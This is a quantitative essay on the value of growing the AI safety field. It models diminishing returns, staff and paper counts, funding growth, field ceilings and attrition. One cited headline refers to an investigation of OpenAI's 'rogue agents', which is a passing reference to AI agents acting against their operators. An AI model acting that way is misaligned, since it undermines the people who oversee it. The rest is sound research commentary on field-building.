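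Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, a range invented for illustration, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold span of that range. The range covers four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5 points. When the field has done 10,000 researcher-years of work, one more raises the chance of success by about 1 in 92,000. At 20,000, one more raises it by half as much. If x is the least work that might be enough, y the most and z the amount done, the chance of success is log(z/x)/log(y/x), and the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/z.

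That argument concerns a single problem, but safety research contains many. *Areas of endeavour* (Cotton-Barratt) extends it to whole fields. If a field's problems range from very easy to very hard, with similar numbers at each level of difficulty, and researchers start with the easy ones, each new batch takes ten times as much work to solve as the last. Returns are then roughly logarithmic in practice as well as in expectation, provided that hard problems aren't much more valuable than easy ones and no single discovery outweighs the rest. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives drug approvals, falling industrial costs and the history of research as real examples.

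*Areas of endeavour* also gives an example where returns fall more slowly. There are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Researchers can't tell which are easy, so they work on all of them at once. Doubling the total work from 1,000 units to 2,000 then divides the value of an extra unit by only 1.4, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.5. With 200 problems, the value falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt doubted that the slower decline was realistic, because it happens as researchers run out of problems, and most growing fields keep finding new ones. Using θ = 0.5 for AI safety therefore needs a different justification.

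### When logarithmic returns fail

The argument from ignorance no longer applies when people know something definite about how much work a task needs. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with a long, predictable part and an unknown part. Until people have done the predictable part, the chance of success is zero, and one more unit of work doesn't raise it. People may also know an upper limit on the work required, if some slow method would certainly succeed eventually.

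Either limit can matter more than compounding. Suppose the field has done 10,000 researcher-years of work by the end of 2026, and this total grows by 20% a year, to about 52,000 in 2035 and 320,000 in 2045. If success requires at least 40,000 researcher-years, extra work achieves nothing if AI arrives now but may help if it arrives in 2035. If 100,000 is certain to be enough, extra work also achieves nothing if AI arrives in 2045, because the field will succeed without it. Leverage then peaks around 2035, even for direct work that never grows. A minimum requirement is thus a separate reason to aim at later worlds, one that doesn't depend on recruits multiplying.

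A commenter under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum post from 2022, gives the example of Covid vaccines. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling the budget from \$1 million to \$2 million would have given no real chance of developing one and distributing it to billions of people, whereas doubling it from \$100 billion to \$200 billion could have. The commenter adds that an early million can be valuable if it leads others to spend more, which is a form of compounding.

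The post and its comments describe other exceptions. Some problems, like a heap of rubbish in a garden, need the same effort for every part, so θ is close to 0. Others can't use more effort yet because nobody knows how to approach them. One commenter notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had said it saw no promising way to attack the core of the AI problem. If that is right, more direct work now achieves little, but recruiting people who will still be in the field when an approach appears may achieve a lot. A field can also be so neglected that it has no organisations to fund. Another commenter looked for one working on adaptation to extreme heat and couldn't find any.

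The effort of running a large field pushes θ upwards. Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) overlooked the extra communication and coordination a larger movement needs, as a foreword added in 2017 acknowledges. Some people also have much more to contribute than others, so the ideal community might include most of those who are very well placed to help and few others. If a programme has already found the best-placed people, a headcount will overstate the value of its later recruits.

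### The estimate of a thousandfold difference

A forum comment on an academic's career advice, posted in September 2022 as a follow-up to the essay *AI x-risk reduction*, shows how much the calculation depends on the growth rate. The academic had suggested that safety might be more achievable on longer timelines, and that short timelines might be less neglected than people thought. The commenter disagreed about neglect, arguing that if the community kept growing at its current pace, worlds in which AI took 20 years might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as worlds in which it took five. On neglectedness alone, having an effect in the five-year worlds might be 1,000 times as important. The commenter allowed that very effective field-building might make up for this in some cases, since its results would have 20 years to accumulate.

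The headline figure, a thousandfold increase over the extra 15 years, requires growth of about 58% a year. At that rate, a field of 1,000 people would have 10 million after 20 years. At 21% a year, it would have about 45,000, and the two worlds would differ by a factor of about 17. These figures assume that total work done grows at the same rate as the field. If only future work counts, growth of 21% a year makes the factor about 28, and a thousandfold difference still requires about 57% a year for two decades.

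The commenter's final estimate was much lower. They put the effect of neglectedness at a factor of 20 per decade, or about 90 over 15 years, then halved the penalty to 10 per decade because the problem might be more tractable in later worlds. Another reader preferred a factor of 3 to 5 per decade but didn't think 10 was crazy.

If the penalty is a factor of 10 per decade, a contribution to field-building must grow by about 26% a year to hold its value, and if it is a factor of 3 to 5, the contribution must grow by 12–17% a year. A contribution growing at 20% a year would be worth 0.4 times its present value in 2045 on the commenter's estimate, but between 1.5 and 4 times its present value on the other reader's. The two would therefore give opposite advice about the same programme, even though they agree that the effect is large.

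The commenter's point about tractability also helps in choosing θ. The commenter suggested a bell curve over the logarithm of the problem's difficulty, instead of treating every factor of ten as equally likely. Under that assumption, each extra unit of effort is worth less as the field grows, unless people know the difficulty quite precisely or the chance of success is far below 1%.

With such a curve, θ is below 1 until the field has done enough work for an even chance of success, exactly 1 at that point, and above 1 afterwards. If the standard deviation of the curve is a factor of ten, θ is about 0.5 when the chance of success is 12%, and 0 when it is about 1%. When the chance of success is lower than that, each extra unit of work is worth more than the last.

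How much people discount later worlds for crowding should therefore depend on how hard they think the problem is. Someone who gives the field a 1% chance of success if AI arrives soon has little reason to discount later worlds, at least until the field has grown enough to improve those odds. Someone who expects success by default should discount them heavily. The even discount at θ = 1 suits someone who thinks the odds are about even, or who has no idea how much work the problem needs.

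### Errors to look for

The most common mistake is to use g where m belongs. The forum copy of the Forethought note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, bases its range of 10–25% on the growth of effective altruism. According to a footnote, the number of people in the community grew by an estimated 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and the top of the range reflects the growth of committed funds. A reader who applies one of these community-wide rates, say 20%, to a single donation and ignores the field's growth would conclude that the donation is worth 5 times as much in 2035 and 32 times as much in 2045. With the field's growth included and θ at 1, both multiples fall to 1.

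Even that may be too generous, because some of a field's growth comes from outside causes such as news about AI. If these account for half of 20% annual growth, the average contribution grows at about 10% a year, and its value falls to 0.46 by 2035. Measuring the field too narrowly also makes the estimate too high. If the community grows by 20% a year but governments and companies raise the whole field's growth to 35%, a contribution that keeps pace with the community is worth 0.35 in 2035 and 0.11 in 2045.

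Another mistake is to count recruits without subtracting losses. Suppose the people a programme has brought in recruit another 30% of their number each year, but 15% leave. The programme could truthfully report 30% growth in recruiting, which would give 4.6 for 2045 in the formula, but the correct m is 15%, which gives 0.45. The calculation should also exclude people who would have joined later anyway, because bringing someone in two years early adds two years of work, not a new line of recruits. Cotton-Barratt warns in *How valuable is movement growth?* that counting new members probably overstates their value, though by less than a factor of ten. Even a fivefold overstatement would eliminate the advantage in the table's 30% row.

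People also compare totals when they should compare added units. The additional workers of 2045 belong in the formula's denominator, where they reduce the value of each extra person. To find what present effort adds, a funder has to compare the field of 2045 with and without today's grant, and value only the difference.

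## Measuring how fast the field has grown and who caused it

The formula uses two growth rates, g for the field and m for what a single contribution leads to. We can estimate g by counting people, papers or money, although the estimates differ widely depending on which we count. We can't measure m directly, because it depends on how much of the field's growth was caused by the people already in it.

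### Counting staff

People in the field often cite the headcount in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates that in 2025 there were about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety work and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is the work of one person employed full time. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, with some data from Kidd at MATS, and then used staff pages, LinkedIn and recent publications to estimate how many people at each one worked on AI safety. For the large AI companies, McAleese relied on their research plans and papers. McAleese describes the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

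McAleese then fitted curves to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the technical side best, with staff growing 21% a year and organisations 24%. A straight line fitted the non-technical side well. The post also gives that side a growth rate of about 30% a year, which matches compounding from the 10 workers listed for 2010 to the 489 listed for 2025. But straight-line growth has no constant percentage rate. A straight line between the same two points adds about 32 people a year, which is only 7% of the 2025 total. If recruits were bringing in more recruits, the non-technical total should curve upwards. McAleese does see growth speeding up around 2023, but a few years are too short to show whether it compounds.

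In 2022 McAleese counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years means growth of 40% a year, almost twice the fitted 21%. But the 21% is for technical staff over fifteen years, the first ten of which were slow, while the 40% is for all staff over the last three. Technical staff alone grew by 26% a year between the two counts. The non-technical count rose fivefold, partly because McAleese listed more organisations the second time. About 120 of the 489 non-technical workers are at organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute.

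The rest of the gap comes from how McAleese estimated past staff numbers. The 2025 analysis assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it opened, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the company's first year, out of a world total of 50. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that the analysis's figure of about 50 was too high. Overestimating the early totals makes growth look slower, since going from 50 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025 requires annual growth of 28%, while going from 30 requires 35%.

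McAleese's earlier model shows how much this assumption matters. It assumed that each organisation grew steadily from almost nothing, estimated growth at 28% a year, and predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The new count was 604, partly because the list of organisations was longer, yet the new fitted growth rate was lower than the old one.

The assumption also hides how fast the field has grown since 2022. McAleese's tables list about 680 people at organisations that existed by the end of that year. Using 680 as the 2022 headcount gives growth of 17% a year afterwards, which is too low because the 680 includes people hired later. The 40% is probably too high, because the 2022 count missed organisations. The true rate for these three years is likely to be between the two. Kidd's figure of 25% falls within that range, but it is not an independent check because Kidd supplied some of McAleese's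 data.

Most of the commenters who objected to the count thought it was too low. One noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always go up. The 2022 post counted fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the 2025 post counted more than 100 for the same year. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who have already been in the field for years, the true number is probably 50–100% higher than the present count, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from the change in the staffing assumption, which weakens the inference.

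Other objections came from people who knew particular organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, while the tables list 10. The researcher also said that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out many university researchers and Chinese groups who do the same work under other names. The tables also overcount in places. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks.

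An undercount makes the growth rate too low only if the missing share rises over time. If McAleese missed half the field every year, the percentage growth would come out the same. Conference papers suggest that the missing share has been rising.

### Counting papers

In 2026 a group of researchers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

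| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of all papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Between 2019 and 2025, the last full year, the number of safety papers roughly doubled every year, while the total number of papers grew by 29% a year. Safety papers' share of the total is a more reliable measure than their number, because anything that leads all researchers to publish more cancels out. The share also allows a comparison with 2026, which is incomplete, since the three conferences have similar shares.

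The early figures are sensitive to small labelling errors. If the model wrongly labelled just 0.3% of other papers as safety papers, those errors would account for about as many papers as it found in 2019, but only about 33 of the 999 it found in 2026. The recent figures are therefore fairly reliable, but the hundredfold increase is much less certain because it starts from only nine papers.

The measurement also uses a language model to classify papers, and people disagree about which ones count as safety. The researchers admit that the boundary with neighbouring subjects, such as fairness or false statements by chatbots, is fuzzy, and they have published their instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can check. They did not score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, because they found language models poor at judging it. Counting conference papers also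 misses much of the field's output, which appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts.

Paper counts by topic help show what kind of work has grown. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has 657 papers, and alignment training has 457. Adversarial robustness, which aims to make systems withstand deliberately misleading inputs, has 298, and red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, has 286. These four topics make up 73% of the total. AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, has only 9 papers. So the growth rate that determines crowding depends on the topic. Someone who joins interpretability has many more new colleagues doing similar work than someone who joins AI control, at least at these conferences.

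### Counting money

Philanthropic funding has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the field's largest funder, committed \$168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and \$351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than \$1 billion that year. It committed \$352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

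The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, compares each funder's giving in 2025 with its expected giving in 2026. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than the foundation's own because it includes a second fund for catastrophic risks.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | \$409m | \$1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | \$0 | \$250m |
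| Longview Philanthropy | \$60m | \$200m |
| Macroscopic | \$30m | \$100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | \$35m | \$64m |
| Eight smaller or newer funders | \$32m | \$238m |
| Total | \$566m | \$1,852m |

The total more than triples from 2025 to 2026, but this overstates the growth. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and two of the smaller funders have no figure for 2025. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience by 1 November. If we include only the funders that gave in 2025, the total rises by a factor of about 2.5.

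Large grants also run for several years. Coefficient's staff recommended more than \$70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research group, and \$68 million over three years for the forecasting organisation Epoch AI. When a foundation starts making longer grants, its commitments rise faster than the work it pays for.

Governments have more recently contributed to the field's growth. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). McAleese had counted 75 people there a year earlier. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about \$10 million for the year. The British figure seems to cover several years, so the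 two budgets can't be compared directly, but the difference is large either way. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Government bodies already make up a large part of the recent growth in staff. In McAleese's tables, 438 people work at organisations that opened after 2022, and 135 of them (31%) work for the British institute, its American counterpart or the European AI Office.

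The growth rate g differs for people and money. If staff grew by 40% in 2026 while funding rose two and a half to three times, money per person would roughly double. Coefficient reports that the fields it funds have more promising projects than people to carry them out, and that a lack of staff time is the main limit on its own growth. A donor's dollar therefore faces far more competition than a researcher's year of work, and the extra money may even make another good researcher more valuable. The formula should use funding growth for donors and staff growth for recruiters, with a different θ for each.

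### Growth relative to AI development

Safety work may also have to keep pace with AI development, because more companies and more kinds of systems mean more to test and more ways for something to go wrong. One commenter under McAleese's post estimated that work on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than work on technical safety. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers was doubling roughly every two years.

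These are rough indicators, since a company's employees include sales staff and lawyers. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that existing measures of the AI workforce often lump together jobs that need very different skills. Spending is even harder to compare. The New York Times contrasts investment in AI safety with the vast sums going into building and selling AI, and reports that Anthropic might soon be worth \$900 billion, up from about \$4 billion at the start of 2023. A company's valuation affects how much it can raise and spend, but doesn't measure its research budget.

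If safety staff grew by 21% a year and capabilities staff by 35%, the ratio of safety to capabilities staff would fall by almost two thirds in nine years. But safety's share of conference papers has risen from 1% to 8% since 2022. McAleese counted only dedicated organisations, while the conference figures include anyone who writes a safety paper, so safety organisations may be growing more slowly than AI development even as safety becomes an ordinary subject for other researchers.

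A falling ratio makes the world more dangerous, but it does not necessarily make present effort worth more. When θ is 1, the fall does not change the value of present effort, because adding 1% to safety work raises the ratio by 1% whether capabilities work is large or small. The ratio starts to matter if it falls so far that success becomes unlikely. On the bell-curve view of difficulty, the discount for crowding is then smaller.

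### The 10–25% range

Forethought's range of 10–25% a year is lower than most of these figures because it measures the growth of the effective altruism community instead. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated the growth in the number of people from 2015 to 2020 that the footnote in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* gives.

The top of the range is based on committed funds, which rose from \$10 billion in 2015 to \$46 billion in 2021. Of the 2021 total, \$16.5 billion came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The footnote gives a growth rate of 24% a year without the FTX money, but growth from \$10 billion to \$29.5 billion is 24% a year only if it takes five years. Over the six years from 2015 to 2021, the rate is about 20%.

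Neither figure measures recruiting in AI safety, and both end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the surge of interest that followed. Committed funds can also grow because a donor's shares rise in price, without anyone persuading a new donor. The range is a reasonable guess at how fast one supporting community grew in a good period, but it is weak evidence for g and even weaker evidence for m.

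### How much growth earlier safety work caused

The conference data include a first attempt to identify who caused the growth. The researchers searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or only a mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a backer from the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one, or 16%. The number of papers with a listed backer grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold. The researchers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but including those would raise the 2026 share to only about 17%.

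Outsiders may have joined the field because AI became important. Safety's share of papers rose from 1.5% to 4.2% between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models a mass product. Companies that sell chatbots need them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so they had commercial reasons to support alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards, which together make up 40% of safety papers. If so, the outsiders would have come even without the early safety workers.

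The other reading is that early work made the subject respectable and gave newcomers problems to work on. The first years of the data contain almost no papers on dangerous-capability tests or deception by AI systems, but safety organisations had discussed both before they became conference topics. A professor who took up one of these problems because of a safety group's report, without any grant or fellowship, would still count as an outsider.

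The share of papers with a tracked backer doesn't show which of these readings is right, because a paper can have a tracked backer without earlier safety work having caused it. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, more than any other tracked organisation when we count every affiliation, but a company of its size would probably employ some safety researchers even if nobody had founded a safety field. The 16% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what earlier safety work caused.

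The British institute's origins are similarly ambiguous. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that they had described AI's abilities as accelerating, with large consequences for jobs, government and national security. The government seems to have been reacting to the technology, but the institute also had a link to people already concerned about safety. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, whose founders started the company with safety as a central aim. The institute probably would not exist without the boom, but it might have been smaller or worked on something else if people had not already spent years thinking about the risks.

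The causes of growth in funding are just as hard to separate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a \$36m grant* reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about \$40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The AI boom would create that money, but whether much of it goes to safety depends partly on what its owners already believe and whether organisations are ready to spend it, both of which earlier safety work influenced.

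When two causes need each other, their shares can add up to more than the whole. Suppose the field would now have 300 people with the early work but no boom, 500 with the boom but no early work, and 1,100 with both. Then the field would lose 600 people without the early work and 800 without the boom. Those losses add up to 1,400, more than the whole field, so it is a mistake to ask how the credit divides. The useful comparison for m is between the later field with and without a particular piece of safety work, given the boom that actually happened.

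### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Some of the necessary data already exist. Fairness and reliability also became more important when millions of people started using chatbots. If the boom alone drew people into safety, papers on those two topics should have gained share at about the same time and by a similar factor. If safety's share grew much more than theirs, something specific to safety also drew people in. That could still be commercial demand, so the comparison would have to separate topics that companies pay for from topics that they mostly ignore.

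Citations would help with that. The study that counted the papers suggests checking how papers with and without a tracked backer cite each other. A paper without one probably owes something to earlier safety work if it uses that work's test sets, methods or definitions. A reference in the first paragraph is much weaker evidence, since authors often add those out of courtesy. A short survey could ask new authors what led them to the subject and what they would otherwise have worked on, although people are not always reliable about their own motives.

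The best evidence would come from comparing university groups that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly lost, which funders such as Coefficient can identify. If colleagues without grants of their own later produced many more safety papers in the winners' departments than in the losers', the money caused growth beyond the people it paid for. If the two sets of departments grew at the same rate, the newcomers would have come without the grants. Researchers could also compare cities with and without a safety research centre, but a difference would be harder to interpret because founders choose promising places.

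### From the field's growth to a contribution's growth

All this evidence affects the estimate of m but not of g. When a field doubles, its size and how much the newcomers crowd the work are the same whoever caused the growth. The cause only changes how much of the doubling a person who joined earlier can count as a result of joining.

Suppose that each year people already in the field recruit new people in proportion to their own number, and that others join regardless. An extra person today then increases only the number of recruits. If the field grows at a rate g per year, and s is the share of that growth that comes from recruits, after subtracting people who leave, then the average contribution grows at m = s × g per year. With g at 20% and s at a quarter, m is 5%. A very good programme may do better than this average and a poor one worse.

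The table gives the value in 2035 of one unit of average present effort, assuming θ = 1. Values are scaled so that the same unit would be worth 1 if AI arrived at the end of 2026. The growth rates are the three from McAleese's counts. The 15% in the last column is the share of the increase in conference papers since 2019 that had a tracked backer, and is only an example of a low value.

| Field growth rate (g) | People in the field cause all growth | They cause half | They cause 15% |
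|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 21% | 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Rapid growth weakens the argument from compounding unless people in the field cause all of that growth. Otherwise, the faster the field grows, the more value present effort loses by 2035. Someone who cites the tripling of funding in 2026 as proof that safety work compounds would have to show that earlier safety work caused most of the increase. If it didn't, the tripling is a reason to focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early.

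The result is less severe if we exclude newcomers who work on unrelated problems. The formula now counts them as competitors, but someone who improves chatbots' refusals does not take the place of someone studying AI control. If most outsiders work on problems that have little to do with catastrophe, the relevant field is smaller and grows more slowly, and its existing members probably cause more of its growth.

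The history can also mislead in the other direction, by making current work look more influential than it is. Even if early work made AI safety respectable, the credit goes to people who worked on it when few others took it seriously. A safety paper in 2019 was one of nine at these conferences and may have shown a sceptical professor that research on the subject was possible. A paper in 2026 is one of about a thousand, and that professor may already have students who publish on safety.

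## Testing whether the growth can continue

The calculations so far assume that the field grows at a constant rate until AI arrives. At 20% a year, the 1,100 people in McAleese's count would become about 35,000 by the end of 2045. Movements rarely grow so steadily for so long, because they run out of willing recruits or the means to employ them. In 2014, Ord expected movement building to level off in this way. The size at which growth stops is the ceiling, K, and it affects the value of present work long before the field reaches it.

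### Why past growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

The logistic curve is the usual model of growth towards a ceiling. It multiplies the growth rate by the share of places that are still empty. A field that is 5% full grows at 95% of its full speed, a half-full field grows at half speed, and a full one stops. If N₀ is the present size, and G = (1 + g)^T is the number of times larger the field would become in T years without a ceiling, then:

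size after T years = K × N₀ × G / (K + N₀(G − 1))

Suppose N₀ is 1,100, g is 20% and the ceiling is 22,000, an illustrative figure twenty times the field's present size. After five years the field would have about 2,550 people, compared with 2,740 without a ceiling. That 7% gap is far smaller than the disagreement over how many people work in the field today. The growth rate would fall from about 19% a year now to about 15% in 2035, which is also too small a change to detect with the existing counts. Fast growth so far is therefore almost no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

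Early growth can be a poor guide to later growth, as it was for Giving What We Can. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt observed that its membership had roughly doubled each year. Another ten years of doubling would have multiplied membership by about a thousand, but by 2025 growth had slowed to about 12% a year.

### What one extra member is worth under a ceiling

To find how much one extra member today adds to the later field, we differentiate the size formula with respect to N₀:

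extra members after T years = K²G / (K + N₀(G − 1))²

With the figures above, adding one member now means 3.5 more members by the end of 2035, counting that person, and 4.9 more by the end of 2045. Without a ceiling, the numbers would be 5.2 and 31.9. The gain peaks at 5.3 members in about 2043, when the field is half full, and falls to 1.4 after 30 years. By then, most of the people the extra member brought in have taken places that somebody else would have filled, and the field ends up with 22,000 people either way.

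These extra members also work in a larger field, 4.3 times its present size in 2035 and 12.5 times in 2045. If θ is 1, dividing by those sizes gives relative values of 0.83 and 0.39, so with the ceiling the contribution counts for less when advanced AI arrives later. Without a ceiling, both values would be 1, the break-even result, because the contribution would grow as fast as the field.

| Ceiling | Extra members by 2035 | Extra members by 2045 | Relative value in 2035 (θ = 1) | Relative value in 2045 (θ = 1) |
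|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 31.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 110,000 | 4.8 | 18.6 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 22,000 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 5,500 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

At θ = 1, the relative value equals the share of places still empty when AI arrives divided by the share empty now, so it can't rise above 1 while the field is growing, however high the ceiling is. The figures are also generous because they assume that people already in the field cause all of its growth.

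A lower θ gives a different pattern. At θ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 22,000, the relative value is 1.7 in 2035 and 1.4 in 2045, so recruiting has more leverage in the middle scenario than in either of the others, which is impossible with constant growth rates.

### Cotton-Barratt's model of awareness and inclination

The logistic curve takes the ceiling as given. In *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), Cotton-Barratt tried to explain where a ceiling comes from. The model places each person on two scales. Awareness is how much the person knows about a movement, and inclination is how favourably they view it, or would view it if they knew more. The movement is made up of people who are high on both. As it grows, more people learn about it, some of whom are hostile. Opponents discourage others from joining and can block policies, so a small group that nobody opposes may influence a government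 more than a large group with vocal enemies.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes four long-run outcomes:

- Saturation: the movement becomes large enough to do all the useful work, and people drift away because nobody needs them.
- Collapse: opinion turns against the movement, or members lose their enthusiasm and stop recruiting.
- Controversy: almost everyone knows about the movement, some support it actively and many don't.
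- Acceptance: almost everyone knows about it and agrees.

Under saturation or acceptance, the movement has a natural final size, and recruiting only helps it reach that size sooner. The benefit is the difference between the final and present sizes, multiplied by the time saved. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra recruits save one day, which is worth 90,000 days of work, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of work. If the final size were only 20,000, each would be worth less than three years.

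The same method works for the logistic example. One extra member of the AI safety field brings its growth forward by about two days and adds about 110 person-years of work in total. But work done after advanced AI arrives comes too late, and only about 19 of those person-years fall before the end of 2035 and about 67 before the end of 2045.

If a movement is controversial, its final size depends on what people come to think of it. Cotton-Barratt imagines a publicity stunt that brings 300 people into a movement of 10,000 but puts off 1% of those who might have joined later. At the present size, the movement loses only 100 people. If it would otherwise have grown to a million, the loss eventually reaches 10,000, and within twenty years of growth levelling off, the stunt has prevented more than twice as much work as it created.

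Small improvements in opinion can also greatly increase the movement's maximum size. If opinions in a population of a billion follow a bell curve, and only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join, the movement has 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds another 35,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore tends to prefer advocacy, which improves opinion among fewer people, to publicity, which makes more people aware of the movement.

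That preference depends on people being persuadable. One early reader of Cotton-Barratt's paper said they would not be surprised if inclination were very hard to change or a movement had a fixed natural maximum. The reader also pointed out that growth could level off because a movement had reached everyone it could, even with plenty of useful work left. We can't settle this with the numerical estimates, which Cotton-Barratt described as "basically pulled out of my head".

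### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Work that raises the ceiling has a more lasting effect than work that only fills the field sooner. Under the logistic formula, raising the ceiling of 22,000 by 1%, or 220 places, adds about 8 people by 2035, 84 by 2045 and 188 after 30 years. One extra member today adds 3.5, 4.9 and 1.4 people at those times. Raising the ceiling by 1% is therefore worth about two recruits today if AI arrives in 2035, 17 if it arrives in 2045 and 130 if it takes 30 years.

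At θ = 1, raising the ceiling is about three and a half times as valuable if AI arrives in 2045 as if it arrives in 2035, even after allowing for the larger field. The argument that work done now counts for more if AI arrives late is therefore stronger for raising the ceiling than for ordinary recruiting. It holds only if the higher ceiling lasts and nobody else would have raised it in the meantime.

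Which work raises the ceiling on growth depends on what sets it. If too few people sympathise with AI safety, advocacy raises it. If plenty of people want to join the field but nobody can employ or supervise them, advocacy does little, and new organisations, experienced managers and reliable funding raise it instead. The training programmes have long queues of applicants, which suggests that the lack of jobs and supervision is the more pressing problem at the moment.

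### Scarce supervisors and people who leave

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would complete research programmes that year. This is about twice the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. A field of that size growing by 20–40% a year adds 220 to 440 people, so it has room for a tenth to a fifth of those fellows, plus any who replace people leaving. The comparison is rough because some people take several fellowships, and others go to universities or companies outside McAleese's count. Still, the gap is large enough that training more researchers may not make the field grow faster.

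The review also reports that many fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants but still don't fill all their places. Extra places would not help such a programme unless it found more applicants who met its standards, or changed the standards. The field can therefore be short of both mentors and suitable applicants, even when thousands apply.

When a shortage of supervisors limits how many newcomers the field can take in, the rate at which people leave determines how large it can become. Suppose existing organisations can absorb 400 newcomers a year and this number doesn't rise. The field stops growing once 400 people leave each year, which happens at about 5,700 people if 7% leave annually and at about 2,400 if 17% do. Persuading experienced people to stay raises this maximum size and also keeps the people who can supervise others.

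Those two rates come from rough data on the effective altruism community. In *Empirical data on value drift*, one member counted acquaintances and found that about 30% of the more involved and 60% of the less involved had drifted away. If that took five years, the yearly losses were about 7% and 17%. Many left after ordinary life changes, such as starting a job, moving to another city or having children. Since people tend to lose touch with those who leave, the author suspected the true figures were higher. But Todd (2020) reviewed further samples in *More empirical data on 'value drift'* and concluded that highly engaged people dropped out less often than earlier estimates had suggested.

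AI safety may retain people better because it offers more of them a career. High shares of alumni are still in the field, such as the 80% that MATS reports for those who finished before 2025. But these figures don't give a yearly departure rate, because the rest include people who never found a job in the field. The figures also come from years when jobs and funding were increasing, and nobody knows how many of these people would stay through a long slump.

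### Drift in aims and damage to reputation

A headcount can't show whether the work on preventing a catastrophe is growing, because the number of people in the field can keep rising while fewer of them do that work. If a fifth of each generation of recruits moves to unrelated problems and recruits for those instead, only about 40% of the fourth generation will be working on the original problem.

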